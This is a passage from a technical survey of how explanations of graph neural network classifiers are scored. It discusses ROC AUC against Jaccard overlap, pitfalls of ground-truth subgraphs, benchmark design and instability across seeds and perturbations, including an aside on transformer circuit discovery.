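The last two columns show why the cut-off is hard to choose. A cut-off of 20 edges recovers nearly all of the ring but also includes at least 14 edges outside it. Himmelhuber and colleagues object to the common practice of setting the cut-off to the motif's known size, because it gives the explainer part of the answer. A user with a real molecule would not know the right size. They suggest searching for a good cut-off on a test set instead, although that still requires some graphs with known explanations.

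They also checked whether the final subgraph still produced the original prediction. For nodes at the top of a house, GNNExplainer's ROC AUC was 0.98, but 66% of its six-edge subgraphs changed the predicted label. A method can therefore have a high ROC AUC even when many of the subgraphs it displays are not sufficient to produce the original prediction.

### When AUC and overlap disagree

AUC and overlap can put two explainers in opposite orders even on a small graph. Consider two rankings of the house graph:

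- Explainer A ranks four house edges first, then two tree edges, then the last two house edges. Only four pairs are in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.97. Its top six edges include four from the house, for a Jaccard index of 0.50.
- Explainer B ranks five house edges first but puts the sixth at the very bottom. Twenty pairs are in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.83. Its top six edges include five from the house, for a Jaccard index of 0.71.

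One badly misplaced edge greatly lowers B's AUC, whereas the Jaccard index is the same whether a missed edge is ranked seventh or last.

Groß and colleagues report both AUC and the Jaccard index in their comparison of B-cos networks with other methods. They rank nodes instead of edges, because B-cos contributions belong to nodes, and compute the Jaccard index between the ground-truth nodes and an equal number of top-ranked nodes. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up the classifier's gradients as the node features go from zero to their actual values. The table gives the mean AUC, then the mean Jaccard index, over five random seeds.

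| Method | BA-2motifs | Benzene rings with two halogens | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| GSAT | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
| B-cos | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.91 |

On BA-2motifs, Integrated Gradients beats GNNExplainer by 0.07 on AUC but trails it by 0.03 on overlap. The difference in overlap is well within the variation between seeds, which was 0.14 for GNNExplainer and 0.12 for Integrated Gradients. The results suggest only that the AUC advantage did not carry over to the top of the ranking. The motif has five nodes, so getting three of them right gives an overlap index of 0.43 and getting four right gives 0.67. All three methods other than B-cos typically scored between these two values.

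High AUCs can also hide large differences in overlap. On MNIST-75sp, Integrated Gradients and B-cos differ by seven points in AUC but by 28 in overlap. GSAT has an AUC of 0.86 on both the benzene and the digit data, but its Jaccard index is 0.48 on one and 0.61 on the other.

Groß and colleagues use the Jaccard index as their primary measure for this reason, and report AUC mainly for comparison with earlier work. They use the true motif size to set the cut-off, a practice that Himmelhuber and colleagues criticise. This allows a fair comparison between explainers, since all of them get the same information, but it probably overstates how good the explanations would look to a user who has to guess the size.

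### Choices that change the number

Two papers can both report "ROC AUC" and still have measured different things.

**Edges or nodes.** Suppose an explainer ranks five of the house's six edges at the top and puts the edge between b and c last. The edge AUC is 0.83. If each node is then given the highest score among its edges, the node AUC is 1, because the other five house edges form a ring through all five house nodes, which therefore rank above every tree node. The edge between b and c is the only thing that distinguishes a house from a ring, so scoring nodes can hide the mistake that matters for this classifier.

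A researcher can pool the edges of all graphs and compute a single AUC, or compute one AUC per graph and take the mean. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues take the mean, weighting every test graph equally. *Prior-Informed Flow Matching for Graph Reconstruction* (2026) does the same for the related task of predicting missing edges.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose that in one house graph the house edges score 0.9 and the other edges 0.6, while in a second house graph they score 0.4 and 0.1. The ranking within each graph is perfect, so the mean AUC is 1. But in the pooled list, the other edges of the first graph outrank the house edges of the second, and the AUC drops to 0.75.

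Pooling can also give a high AUC to an explainer that doesn't distinguish between edges within a graph. Suppose two graphs have 30 edges each, with 20 in the ground truth for the first graph and two for the second. An explainer scores every edge of the first graph at 0.9 and every edge of the second at 0.1. All the edges within each graph are tied, so the mean AUC is 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.82.

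The AUC also depends on which graphs are included and which edges count as negatives. A graph with no ground-truth edges has no AUC, so researchers have to leave it out of a mean, but its edges can still count as negatives in a pooled list. For node classification, researchers also have to choose whether to take negatives from the whole graph or only from the neighbourhood that can affect the node. Distant edges are easy to rank low because the classifier's output cannot depend on them. Including them raises the AUC without improving the explanation, just as the 180 extra edges in the earlier example raised it from 0.70 to 0.97. If several houses lie near a node, the score also depends on whether the neighbouring houses count as positives.

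**Hard masks.** SubgraphX returns a subgraph, not a score for every edge. We can compute an AUC by giving selected edges a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, but most pairs are then ties. With half credit, the result simplifies to

AUC = ½ · (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate).

Thresholding an explainer's ranking into a hard mask can raise or lower its AUC, depending on the cutoff. In the first example, the AUC is 0.90 for the full ranking, 0.78 for a hard mask of the top six edges, and 0.95 for a hard mask of the top eight.

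*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* avoids this problem by leaving SubgraphX out of its AUC comparison, because SubgraphX provides no edge weights. The AUC in that comparison measures how stable an explanation is under noise. The positives are the explainer's own top k edges on the original graph, and the scores are its edge weights on a noisy copy. A high AUC means that the original top k edges still tend to rank above the rest on the noisy copy, whether or not the explanation was correct.

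Bui and colleagues do include SubgraphX, and say they compared binary masks with the ground-truth edges for all methods. At least one of their results, an AUC of 0.002 for PGExplainer on BA-HouseOrGrid, does not fit that description. By the formula above, a binary mask could score that low only if it selected almost every edge outside the motif and none inside, but they limited explanations to the size of the ground truth. They probably used soft scores for PGExplainer and binary masks for some of the other methods. If so, the AUCs in their comparison are not all directly comparable.

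**Processing before scoring.** *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) applied a sigmoid and a threshold to the scores from a saliency map, a simple gradient method, on BA-Shapes. The AUC changed with both the sigmoid's temperature and the threshold. In exact arithmetic, a sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so changing the temperature alone should not affect the AUC. But a computer stores both σ(50) and σ(60) as exactly 1, which turns a correctly ordered pair into a tie. Such rounding is a likely cause of the temperature's effect, because the temperatures ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁵. The paper reports an average over that range.

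### What a ranking leaves out

AUC depends only on how the explainer ranks the edges, so an explainer can get a perfect AUC without producing a usable subgraph. Suppose it scores every house edge at 0.30 and every other edge at 0.10. The AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 gives an empty explanation, and a threshold of 0.05 gives the whole graph.

For the same reason, AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. Scores of 0.51 for the house and 0.49 for the tree give the same AUC as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although a user could see much more clearly where to choose a cutoff with the second set.

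Connectedness does not affect the AUC either. If two tree edges score above every house edge, 12 pairs are ranked wrongly, whether the two edges are attached to the house or lie at the far end of the tree. A chemist might accept a functional group with one extra bond attached, but might be misled by the same group with an extra bond on the other side of the molecule.

ROC AUC also counts errors at the bottom of the ranking as much as errors at the top. If an explainer moves its worst-placed house edge from rank 26 to rank 20, the AUC rises by 6/120, or 0.05. A user who looks at only the first six edges, or even the first fifteen, sees no change, so a five-point improvement in a results table may not be visible in the explanations.

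### Scores below one half

An AUC well below 0.5 means the explainer has separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found a clear case when they compared their additive model, AMIGA, with other methods. The task, BA-Reg 2, was to predict the number of houses in a graph of 120 nodes. Although BA-Reg 2 is a regression task, the scoring works the same way as for classification, with the nodes of all the houses as positives.

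| Method | BA-Reg 1 | BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 on BA-Reg 2, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five seeds. In an average test graph, a random house node outranked a random non-house node only 22% of the time. On BA-Reg 1, where the target was the sum of the features on the house nodes, it scored 0.88.

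The network's predictions on BA-Reg 2 were off by only 0.17 on average, so it could count houses. The paper does not explain why Integrated Gradients nevertheless ranked the base graph above the houses. One possible reason is that the base graph has hubs, and nodes with many neighbours may get large attributions in a network that sums messages.

The treatment of signs may be another reason. The researchers added up each node's attributions and then ranked the nodes by absolute value, so strong evidence against a high count ranked as high as strong evidence for it. If each house node contributes +0.3 and each other node −0.5, ranking by signed values gives an AUC of 1, while ranking by absolute values gives 0. Both rankings are legitimate, since signed values identify nodes that raise the output and absolute values identify nodes that affect it in either direction.

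Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC from 0.22 to 0.78, but this is not a legitimate fix, because a user would need the ground truth to know that the ranking was backwards. On BA-Reg 1, the same reversal would lower the AUC from 0.88 to 0.12. A very low AUC is better treated as a reason to check for a sign error, a reversed mask, or a classifier that treats the motif and the base graph differently from what the dataset's makers expected.

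Low values occur for graph classifiers too. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* reports a mean AUC of 0.133 for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.045. GNNExplainer's AUC on the same data was 0.499, which is about chance. PGExplainer had learned to distinguish the motif from the base graph, but it consistently gave the base higher scores.

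### Circuits inside transformers

The same measure is now used to score explanations of transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents a transformer as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the paths along which components pass information to one another. A circuit is a small subgraph sufficient to reproduce a particular behaviour. Finding one is much like finding an explanation subgraph, except that the graph is the network itself instead of its input.

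Nobody knows the correct circuits of ordinary language models, so the researchers used small transformers trained to follow known programs. Most came from the InterpBench benchmark, and the researchers trained eight more the same way. They trained a GNN, which they call Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), on 25 cases with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. They also adapted PGExplainer to the task, fitting it separately to each case. For comparison, they ran ACDC, which tests removing one edge at a time, and EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients.

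In their main evaluation, they tested circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, instead of at every possible threshold, and joined the resulting points of the ROC curve with straight lines. By this measure, EAP-IG had the highest median AUC, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and GCL at 0.946.

They then recomputed the curves with a threshold at every distinct score, or at every available setting for methods that do not score edges directly. ACDC moved to first place with a median of 0.979, and PGExplainer fell from second to fifth.

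| Method | Median AUC, all thresholds | Mean average precision | Median precision at circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.534 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.500 |

The choice of thresholds matters because a straight line between two points on the ROC curve treats all edges ranked between the two cut-offs as tied. The median test graph has 262 edges, so the ten sizes allow at most 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 13, 26, 52, 131 and 262 edges. The order of the edges ranked 53 to 131 therefore doesn't affect the AUC, and neither does the order of the last 131. An explainer that ranks a few circuit edges very low can have a much lower AUC with every threshold than with only these ten.

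Tan and colleagues keep the ten sizes as their main evaluation because it applies the same cut-offs to every method. That is reasonable, though neither evaluation is neutral. In the alternative, ACDC provides at most 16 points of its own, while the scoring methods provide one for each distinct score. The GCL result in the AUC column also comes from a different version of the network, because the researchers selected the best version separately for each evaluation. With only 16 test cases, small differences between the methods should carry little weight.

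The last column limits each circuit to the size of the true one, which contains 5.7% of the edges in the median case. With this limit, GCL had a precision of 0.534 and a recall of 0.462, although its AUC in the main evaluation was 0.946. ACDC's AUC in that evaluation was slightly lower, but its precision (0.708) and recall (0.562) were higher than GCL's under the size limit.

Removing message passing from GCL, so that it had to score each path without information from the others, also lowered AUC much less than precision and recall. In the main evaluation, the median AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.926, while precision at the circuit's size fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300.

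## When the classifier does not use the ground-truth subgraph

ROC AUC, precision and the Jaccard index all compare an explanation with the ground-truth subgraph, which is the part of the graph that the dataset's makers used to set the label. But an explainer is supposed to show what a trained classifier uses to predict the label, which may be different. If the classifier ignores the planted house, a correct explanation gets a low score and an incorrect one can get a perfect score.

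Researchers often assume that the classifier uses the ground-truth subgraph. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), for instance, computes AUC on the grounds that a well-trained GNN should follow the predefined explanations. Rathee and colleagues are more cautious, noting that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision.

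Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, described five ways the assumption can fail. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises them as a class the network predicts by default, redundant evidence, answers a trivial method can find, a poorly trained network, and an architecture that makes other parts of the graph matter.

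### A class predicted by default

A classifier can separate houses from rings by recognising only one of them. For example, it could output "house" if the graph contains a complete house, and "ring" otherwise.

In a house graph, a faithful explainer ranks the six house edges above the other 20, so its AUC is 1. In a ring graph, no deletion changes the label, so a faithful explainer gives all 25 edges the same score and its AUC is 0.5. If there are equally many graphs of each class, the explainer's mean AUC is 0.75.

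An explainer that highlights any motif, whatever the classifier does, scores 1.0 on both classes. Its explanations of "ring" are wrong, because the classifier would predict the same label without the ring, but it beats the faithful explainer by 25 points. The classifier predicts "ring" because there is no house, which an edge mask can't show, since it can only mark edges that exist.

As with the roof formula, the classifier labels even an empty graph "ring", so GNNExplainer's ranking of the edges would depend mostly on the random starting weights.

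A network with only two classes has to label a bare tree "house" or "ring", even though the tree contains neither motif. If its default is "ring", deleting the ring from a ring graph leaves the label unchanged. The ring may still count as evidence. For example, if the network's score is 4 for a house graph, −1 for a bare tree and −4 for a ring graph, where a negative score means "ring", the ring makes the network more confident but doesn't change the label.

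Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring only the class whose motif the network detects. They must first find out which class that is, because another network trained on the same data might detect rings and output "house" by default.

### The other four pitfalls

When evidence is redundant, part of the motif is enough for the prediction. The roof formula used earlier, for example, needs only the triangle. A faithful explainer ranks the three roof edges first and gives the other 23 edges equal scores. The roof edges rank higher in all 60 of their comparisons with edges outside the house, and the other three house edges tie in all 60 of theirs, so the AUC is 90/120, or 0.75. The formula predicts "ring" by default, so the AUC for that class is 0.5 and the mean over both classes is 0.625, even though every explanation is correct.

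Trivial answers make a poor explainer look good. In node classification, the motif usually surrounds the node, so a method that marks the nearest edges can do well without running the classifier. Personalised PageRank, a slightly more refined version of this method, simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the node and ranks the other nodes by how often the walk visits them. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers, found that Personalised PageRank performed best on the synthetic benchmarks.

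A poorly trained network may not have learned the motif, and then a low AUC is weak evidence about the explainer. Even a network with high accuracy may not have learned the motif, as with the edge-counting classifier.

The architecture can also make edges outside the motif matter. A standard graph convolutional network (GCN) divides the message between nodes i and j by √((1 + d_i)(1 + d_j)), where d_i is the number of neighbours of node i. In the example, node d has two neighbours and node e has three, including one in the tree, so the message between them has a weight of 1/√12, or 0.29. Deleting the edge into the tree raises this weight to 0.33. The edge therefore affects the calculation inside the house, but it is labelled irrelevant in the ground truth.

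### The benchmarks built to avoid the pitfalls

Faber and colleagues still saw a use for ground truth. According to Chaszczewicz, they considered tests that remove parts of real graphs unreliable and recommended synthetic data with better ground truth. They built three benchmarks, called Infection, Negative Evidence and Community. He and colleagues later rebuilt the first two.

In Infection, a random directed graph has 1,000 nodes, of which 50 are infected. The network predicts each node's distance in steps from the nearest infected node, with a single class for five or more. The ground truth is the shortest path, which makes the trivial answer much less useful. Each node has about four incoming edges, so for a node three steps from the nearest infected one, up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 edges lie within three steps, and only three of them form the path.

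He and colleagues scored only nodes with a unique shortest path, which removes one source of multiple correct answers. They also left out the class for five or more steps, because it has no path to mark. Their network classified every test node correctly, and a search for the path that contributed most to its output recovered 99.07% of the true paths. This is good evidence that the network relied on those paths. The ground-truth path is still incomplete as an explanation, because the label "three steps" also depends on no infected node being closer.

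Negative Evidence tests whether an explainer can distinguish evidence against a label from irrelevant edges. The graph has 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey, and the label is whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Edges to blue nodes are evidence against the label "red", and edges to grey nodes are irrelevant. GNNExplainer's mask doesn't separate the two, as explained earlier, but He and colleagues found a simple remedy for two-class tasks. They ran GNNExplainer again with the opposite label and subtracted the second mask from the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients, which recover the ground truth in this task.

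Faber and colleagues tested several gradient methods along with GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. Chaszczewicz reports that the two graph-specific explainers did not do well, that the gradient methods had mixed results, and that no method mastered all three benchmarks. Because Infection and Negative Evidence are node classification tasks, they provide only indirect evidence about explanations of graph classifiers.

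A better ground truth does not fix the faults of the score. Longa and colleagues also used Infection and chose the explainer with the most plausible explanations for each network. Plausibility was fairly high over the whole dataset, but the masks in the examples they show hardly resembled the true path.

### Two valid answers in the same dataset

The edge-counting shortcut occurs in practice. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of network on four synthetic datasets. Two of them, GIN and GraphConv, learn separate weights for each layer. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), applies one fixed random layer repeatedly and trains only the final classifier. The best network of each kind reached 100% accuracy on every dataset.

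The researchers found that in three of the datasets, the average number of neighbours per node is enough to determine the label.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average neighbours, class 0 | Average neighbours, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | Ring | House | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No motif | Grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
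| HouseColors | Blue house | Green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

For BA-2motifs, these averages correspond to 25 edges in a ring graph of 25 nodes and 26 in a house graph, as in the running example. The base graphs must therefore be trees, so every closed loop lies inside the motif. A program that marks all edges on closed loops would get a perfect AUC on this dataset without access to the classifier.

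Fontanesi and colleagues made a second answer key for the degree rule and scored the same explanations against both keys. The second key marks the well-connected nodes that raise the average degree. The table gives the AUCs for class activation mapping (CAM), which splits the class score of a network with sum pooling into one contribution per node.

| Dataset | Network | AUC, motif key | AUC, degree key |
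|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA-2motifs | GraphConv | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GraphConv | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.696 | 1.000 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GraphConv | 0.953 | 0.900 |

GESN matches the degree key perfectly on all three datasets. If it does use the degree rule, CAM explained it correctly, but an ordinary benchmark would have scored CAM at only 0.70 to 0.81. These scores are well above 0.5 because the two keys overlap. For example, the two shoulder nodes in a house have three neighbours each.

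Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GraphConv rely more on the motif rule, but the evidence for this is less consistent. On BA-2motifs, GraphConv matches the degree key better. For GIN on BA2grid, CAM matches the motif key better, but Integrated Gradients matches the degree key better, with an AUC of 1.000 against 0.863. The researchers suspect that gradients are biased towards well-connected nodes when the features carry no information. That is plausible, but it shows that the method is circular, because it uses explainers whose reliability is in question to find out what a classifier does.

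In HouseColors, where the average number of neighbours doesn't separate the classes, CAM and Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.947 against the ground-truth motif for all three networks. The lack of that shortcut may explain the high scores, but HouseColors also differs from the other datasets in having informative node features.

### Layers and weights can change the rule

In a companion study, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), the same researchers varied the number of layers. They kept every configuration with a mean cross-validation accuracy above 90% and compared its CAM explanations with both keys. They also added PNA, a network that adjusts its messages using each node's number of neighbours. The table shows the average AUCs on BA-2motifs, with the motif key first and the degree key second.

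| Layers | GIN | GraphConv | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.97 |

One-layer networks can only use the degree pattern, because the only information each node has is its number of neighbours, as in the one-layer toy network. GIN switches to the motif pattern at two layers and GraphConv at three, while PNA uses the degree pattern at every depth tested.

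Networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different rules. Among two-layer GINs, explanations of networks with a small weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, matched the degree key better, while explanations of those with a large norm matched the motif key better. One-layer GINs showed no such pattern. This correlation does not show that larger weights cause the switch, but it means that knowing the dataset and the architecture may not be enough to choose the right key.

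### The entropy of the planted motif

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested the ground-truth subgraph more directly, without relying on an explainer. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that gives the classifier's prediction low entropy, so they measured this entropy for the planted house, using a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes. They compared it with the entropy for the whole receptive field of the node being classified (everything that can affect its predicted label) and for the node alone.

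| Input | Top of house | Shoulder | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For shoulder nodes, the whole receptive field has lower entropy than the house, but only by 0.03. For top nodes, the house has barely lower entropy than the node alone. The paper gives no measure of variation for these averages. A house on its own also differs from the graph the network was trained on, which may raise its entropy.

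Comparing the house with smaller motifs gives more convincing evidence. For left shoulder nodes, the roof triangle and the square below it each led to the correct label about as often as the full house, with similarly low entropy. The full house therefore contains redundant evidence for the trained network. An explainer that returned only the triangle would give a good, more compact explanation, but it would count as incomplete against the ground-truth subgraph.

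Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest choosing the ground-truth subgraph after training the classifier. For each class, a researcher would test several candidate motifs around the node and keep the one with the best combination of entropy and accuracy. This method handles redundant evidence because a smaller motif can replace the planted one. However, it can only find motifs the researcher thought to test, and using entropy to choose the ground truth favours explainers such as GNNExplainer that also minimise entropy.

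### Checking the classifier before scoring the explainer

Another option is to keep the original ground-truth subgraph but confirm that the classifier uses it. Deleting the motif is not enough to confirm this. The table shows how three classifiers from the running example respond to altered graphs. Any edge added to the tree joins nodes that are far enough apart to avoid creating a triangle.

| Graph | House detector | Roof detector | Edge counter |
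|---|---|---|---|
| House graph | House | House | House |
| House graph without the house | Ring | Ring | Ring |
| House graph with one tree edge deleted | House | House | Ring |
| House graph with edge d–e moved into the tree | Ring | House | House |
| Ring graph with one edge added to the tree | Ring | Ring | House |

Deleting the house changes all three predictions, so even the edge counter would pass if this were the only test. Deleting a tree edge identifies the edge counter, because its label changes while the house is intact. Moving edge d–e breaks the house but keeps the triangle and the total number of edges, which distinguishes the house detector from the roof detector. All three also label the bare tree "ring", so the ring graphs should be left out of the score.

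The carbon-replacement test in *B-XAIC* is a check of this kind, with the advantage that it leaves the rest of the molecule's structure intact.

*GInX-Eval* instead removes edges from the graphs, retrains the network and measures how informative the missing edges were. Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar graphs, but it doesn't directly measure which edges the original network used. If the label has two sufficient causes, a retrained network can use the second when the first is removed, so its accuracy may not fall even if the original network relied entirely on the first.

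Checks on the original classifier can detect a default class, redundant evidence, poor training and an architecture that uses other parts of the graph. A failed check doesn't always mean that the classifier ignores the motif, because an altered graph can change the prediction merely by being unlike the training graphs. The checks also can't prevent trivial explanations from scoring well. Even if the classifier detects houses, marking every closed loop in BA-2motifs gets a perfect score. The simplest protection is to report the AUC of such a baseline alongside the explainers' AUCs.

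### Building data with one usable rationale

Dataset designers can make the shortcuts useless. For houses and rings, they could add edges to the ring graphs' trees until both classes have the same number of edges. They could also add a third class of graphs without a motif. The network could then use that class as its default and would need evidence to predict either "house" or "ring". The class for five or more steps in Infection has a similar role.

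This approach mainly addresses default classes and redundant evidence. If the base graph is chosen carefully, for example with loops outside the motif, it can also rule out trivial answers. It does not guarantee that a network will learn the intended rule, so the accuracy and the architecture still need checking. It is also hard to exclude every alternative rule. ShapeGGen was designed with these pitfalls in mind, but a classifier can still predict its labels from node features instead of motifs.

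The result may also generalise poorly to real graphs. *GraphFramEx* criticises synthetic benchmarks for being too simple to support broad conclusions, and a dataset with exactly one usable rationale is simpler still. A real molecule may be toxic for several reasons, and a useful explainer has to work in such cases.

### The case for trusted annotations

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) accepts that AUC is only as reliable as the ground-truth annotations, but still uses it as the main measure of explanation quality. It argues that when the annotations are trustworthy, AUC is a more direct test than fidelity, which depends on predictions for altered graphs and can reward oversized explanations.

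The paper's results for mutagenic molecules illustrate this. GAT, a network that scores edges by learned attention, changed its label for only 0.37% of molecules when given its own explanation instead of the full graph. But its average edge weight was 89%, so the explanation kept most of the molecule. GSAT changed its label for 1.11% of molecules, with an average edge weight of 44%. GAT looks better by fidelity, even though GSAT has the higher AUC (0.990 against 0.917).

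This is a good argument against relying on fidelity alone, but it holds only if the annotations match what the classifier uses. The paper says that earlier work independently verified this for all four of its datasets. One of them is BA-2motifs, and the networks have two GIN layers, the same depth at which Fontanesi and colleagues found that ordinary GIN classifiers could follow either rule. Training a self-explaining network may push it towards the motif, so the verification could well be right, but a result verified on one set of trained networks does not necessarily hold for another.

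Trusted annotation therefore does not by itself remove any of the five pitfalls. It replaces a doubtful ground-truth subgraph with one that makes chemical or visual sense, which helps when the main worry is whether the ground truth describes the task correctly. A network can still predict the right label without using that subgraph, and only testing that particular network can rule this out.

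## Why the same explainer gives different subgraphs and different scores

GNNExplainer can return two different subgraphs when run twice on the same molecule, and two papers that test it on the same dataset can report very different AUCs. The subgraph can change with the random seed, small edits to the input, and the rule that turns edge scores into a subgraph. The published score also depends on the classifier, the code, and the scoring protocol.

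### New seeds and new settings

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) examines how much GNNExplainer's output varies between classifiers that are all perfectly accurate. The simplest task was to distinguish two kinds of random graph, both with 300 nodes and about three edges per node. In an Erdős–Rényi (ER) graph, edges join random pairs of nodes, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. A Barabási–Albert (BA) graph has a few hubs with many neighbours.

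The harder tasks started from four real networks, including the US airport network. The researchers generated 300 randomised versions of each, in three classes. The first class kept only the numbers of nodes and edges, the second also kept each node's number of neighbours, and the third also kept how often nodes with given numbers of neighbours are joined.

These graphs contain no planted motif, so the study used GNNExplainer's feature mask instead of its edge mask. Each node had four features:

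- its degree, which is its number of neighbours
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves joined
- its core number, the largest k for which the node lies in a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours

The researchers trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers, then repeated the experiment with another random seed and with a different node vector length.

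Every classifier reached 100% accuracy, but feature importance changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the vector length and the seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call some of the changes between seeds extreme. In the ER and BA task, only the clustering coefficient had consistent importance, which was low throughout.

The experiment can't show where the variation between seeds comes from. A new seed may produce a classifier that relies on different features, in which case the explanation should change. It may also make GNNExplainer converge to a different local minimum, which would be a fault of the explainer. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov mention both possibilities. Running the explainer with several seeds on one fixed classifier would distinguish between the two.

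They also report that neighbour degree and core number often mattered as much as degree, or more. They had expected degree to be the most important feature because ER and BA graphs differ mainly in their degree distributions.

This is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than the variation between seeds, because core number also separates the two classes. In a BA graph where each new node adds three edges, the newest node in any subgraph has at most three neighbours there, so no core number can exceed 3. Practically every node has a core number of exactly 3. An ER graph of the same density typically has some nodes with core numbers above 3 and some below. A classifier could therefore classify every graph correctly using core number alone. When several features are each enough, which one a network uses may be close to arbitrary.

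### Measuring whether two explanations agree

Several measures compare two explanations of the same graph. The Jaccard index compares the top k edges of each. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two complete rankings, and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. An AUC can also be computed, using the top edges of the first explanation as the positives and the edge scores from the second as the predictions.

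These measures can give completely different results. Suppose one run on the 26-edge house graph ranks the six house edges first, and a second run changes the ranking in one of two ways.

| Second run | Jaccard index, top six | Rank correlation | AUC against first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| House edges stay on top, the other 20 reverse their order | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| House edges swap places with the next six | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

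The rank correlation is close to zero in the top row, where a user who looks at six edges sees no change, and high in the bottom row, where the user sees an entirely different subgraph. The Jaccard index comes closest to what the user sees, but it depends on k, and two random selections of six edges from 26 have an average index of 0.14 rather than zero.

### Small changes to the input

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define instability as the distance between the explanation of an input and the explanation of a slightly perturbed copy. They derive upper bounds on it for three methods: a plain gradient method, GraphMask, and GraphLIME, which fits a simple model to the features around a node. For the gradient method, the bound is

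‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ γ · ‖x′ − x‖,

where x and x′ are a node's original and perturbed features and γ grows with the network's weights. Larger weights therefore leave room for less stable explanations. For GraphMask, the limit is a constant times the change in the classifier's vectors for an edge's two end nodes.

There is no such bound for GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. The gradient bound also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The theorem assumes only that the activation function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU meets this condition, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two inputs on either side of zero can therefore have quite different gradients however close they are, so no fixed γ works.

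The experiments are more informative about the mask-based methods. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges or features and measured a normalised distance between the hard masks for a node and its perturbed copy. If this distance is the share of entries that differ, two unrelated random selections would score 2 · ¼ · ¾ = 0.375 on average. GNNExplainer scored between 0.374 and 0.377 on three node classification datasets about credit and bail. By this measure, its two explanations had no more in common than two random selections.

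For graph classification on MUTAG, GNNExplainer's instability was 0.490, compared with 0.366 for random edges and 0.492 for random node features. Random node features are the fairer baseline because the paper groups GNNExplainer with the methods that explain node features, but GNNExplainer hardly improves on that baseline either. The perturbations added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about a tenth of the feature values, which is not a tiny change, so the results are weak evidence about the infinitesimal changes in the definition.

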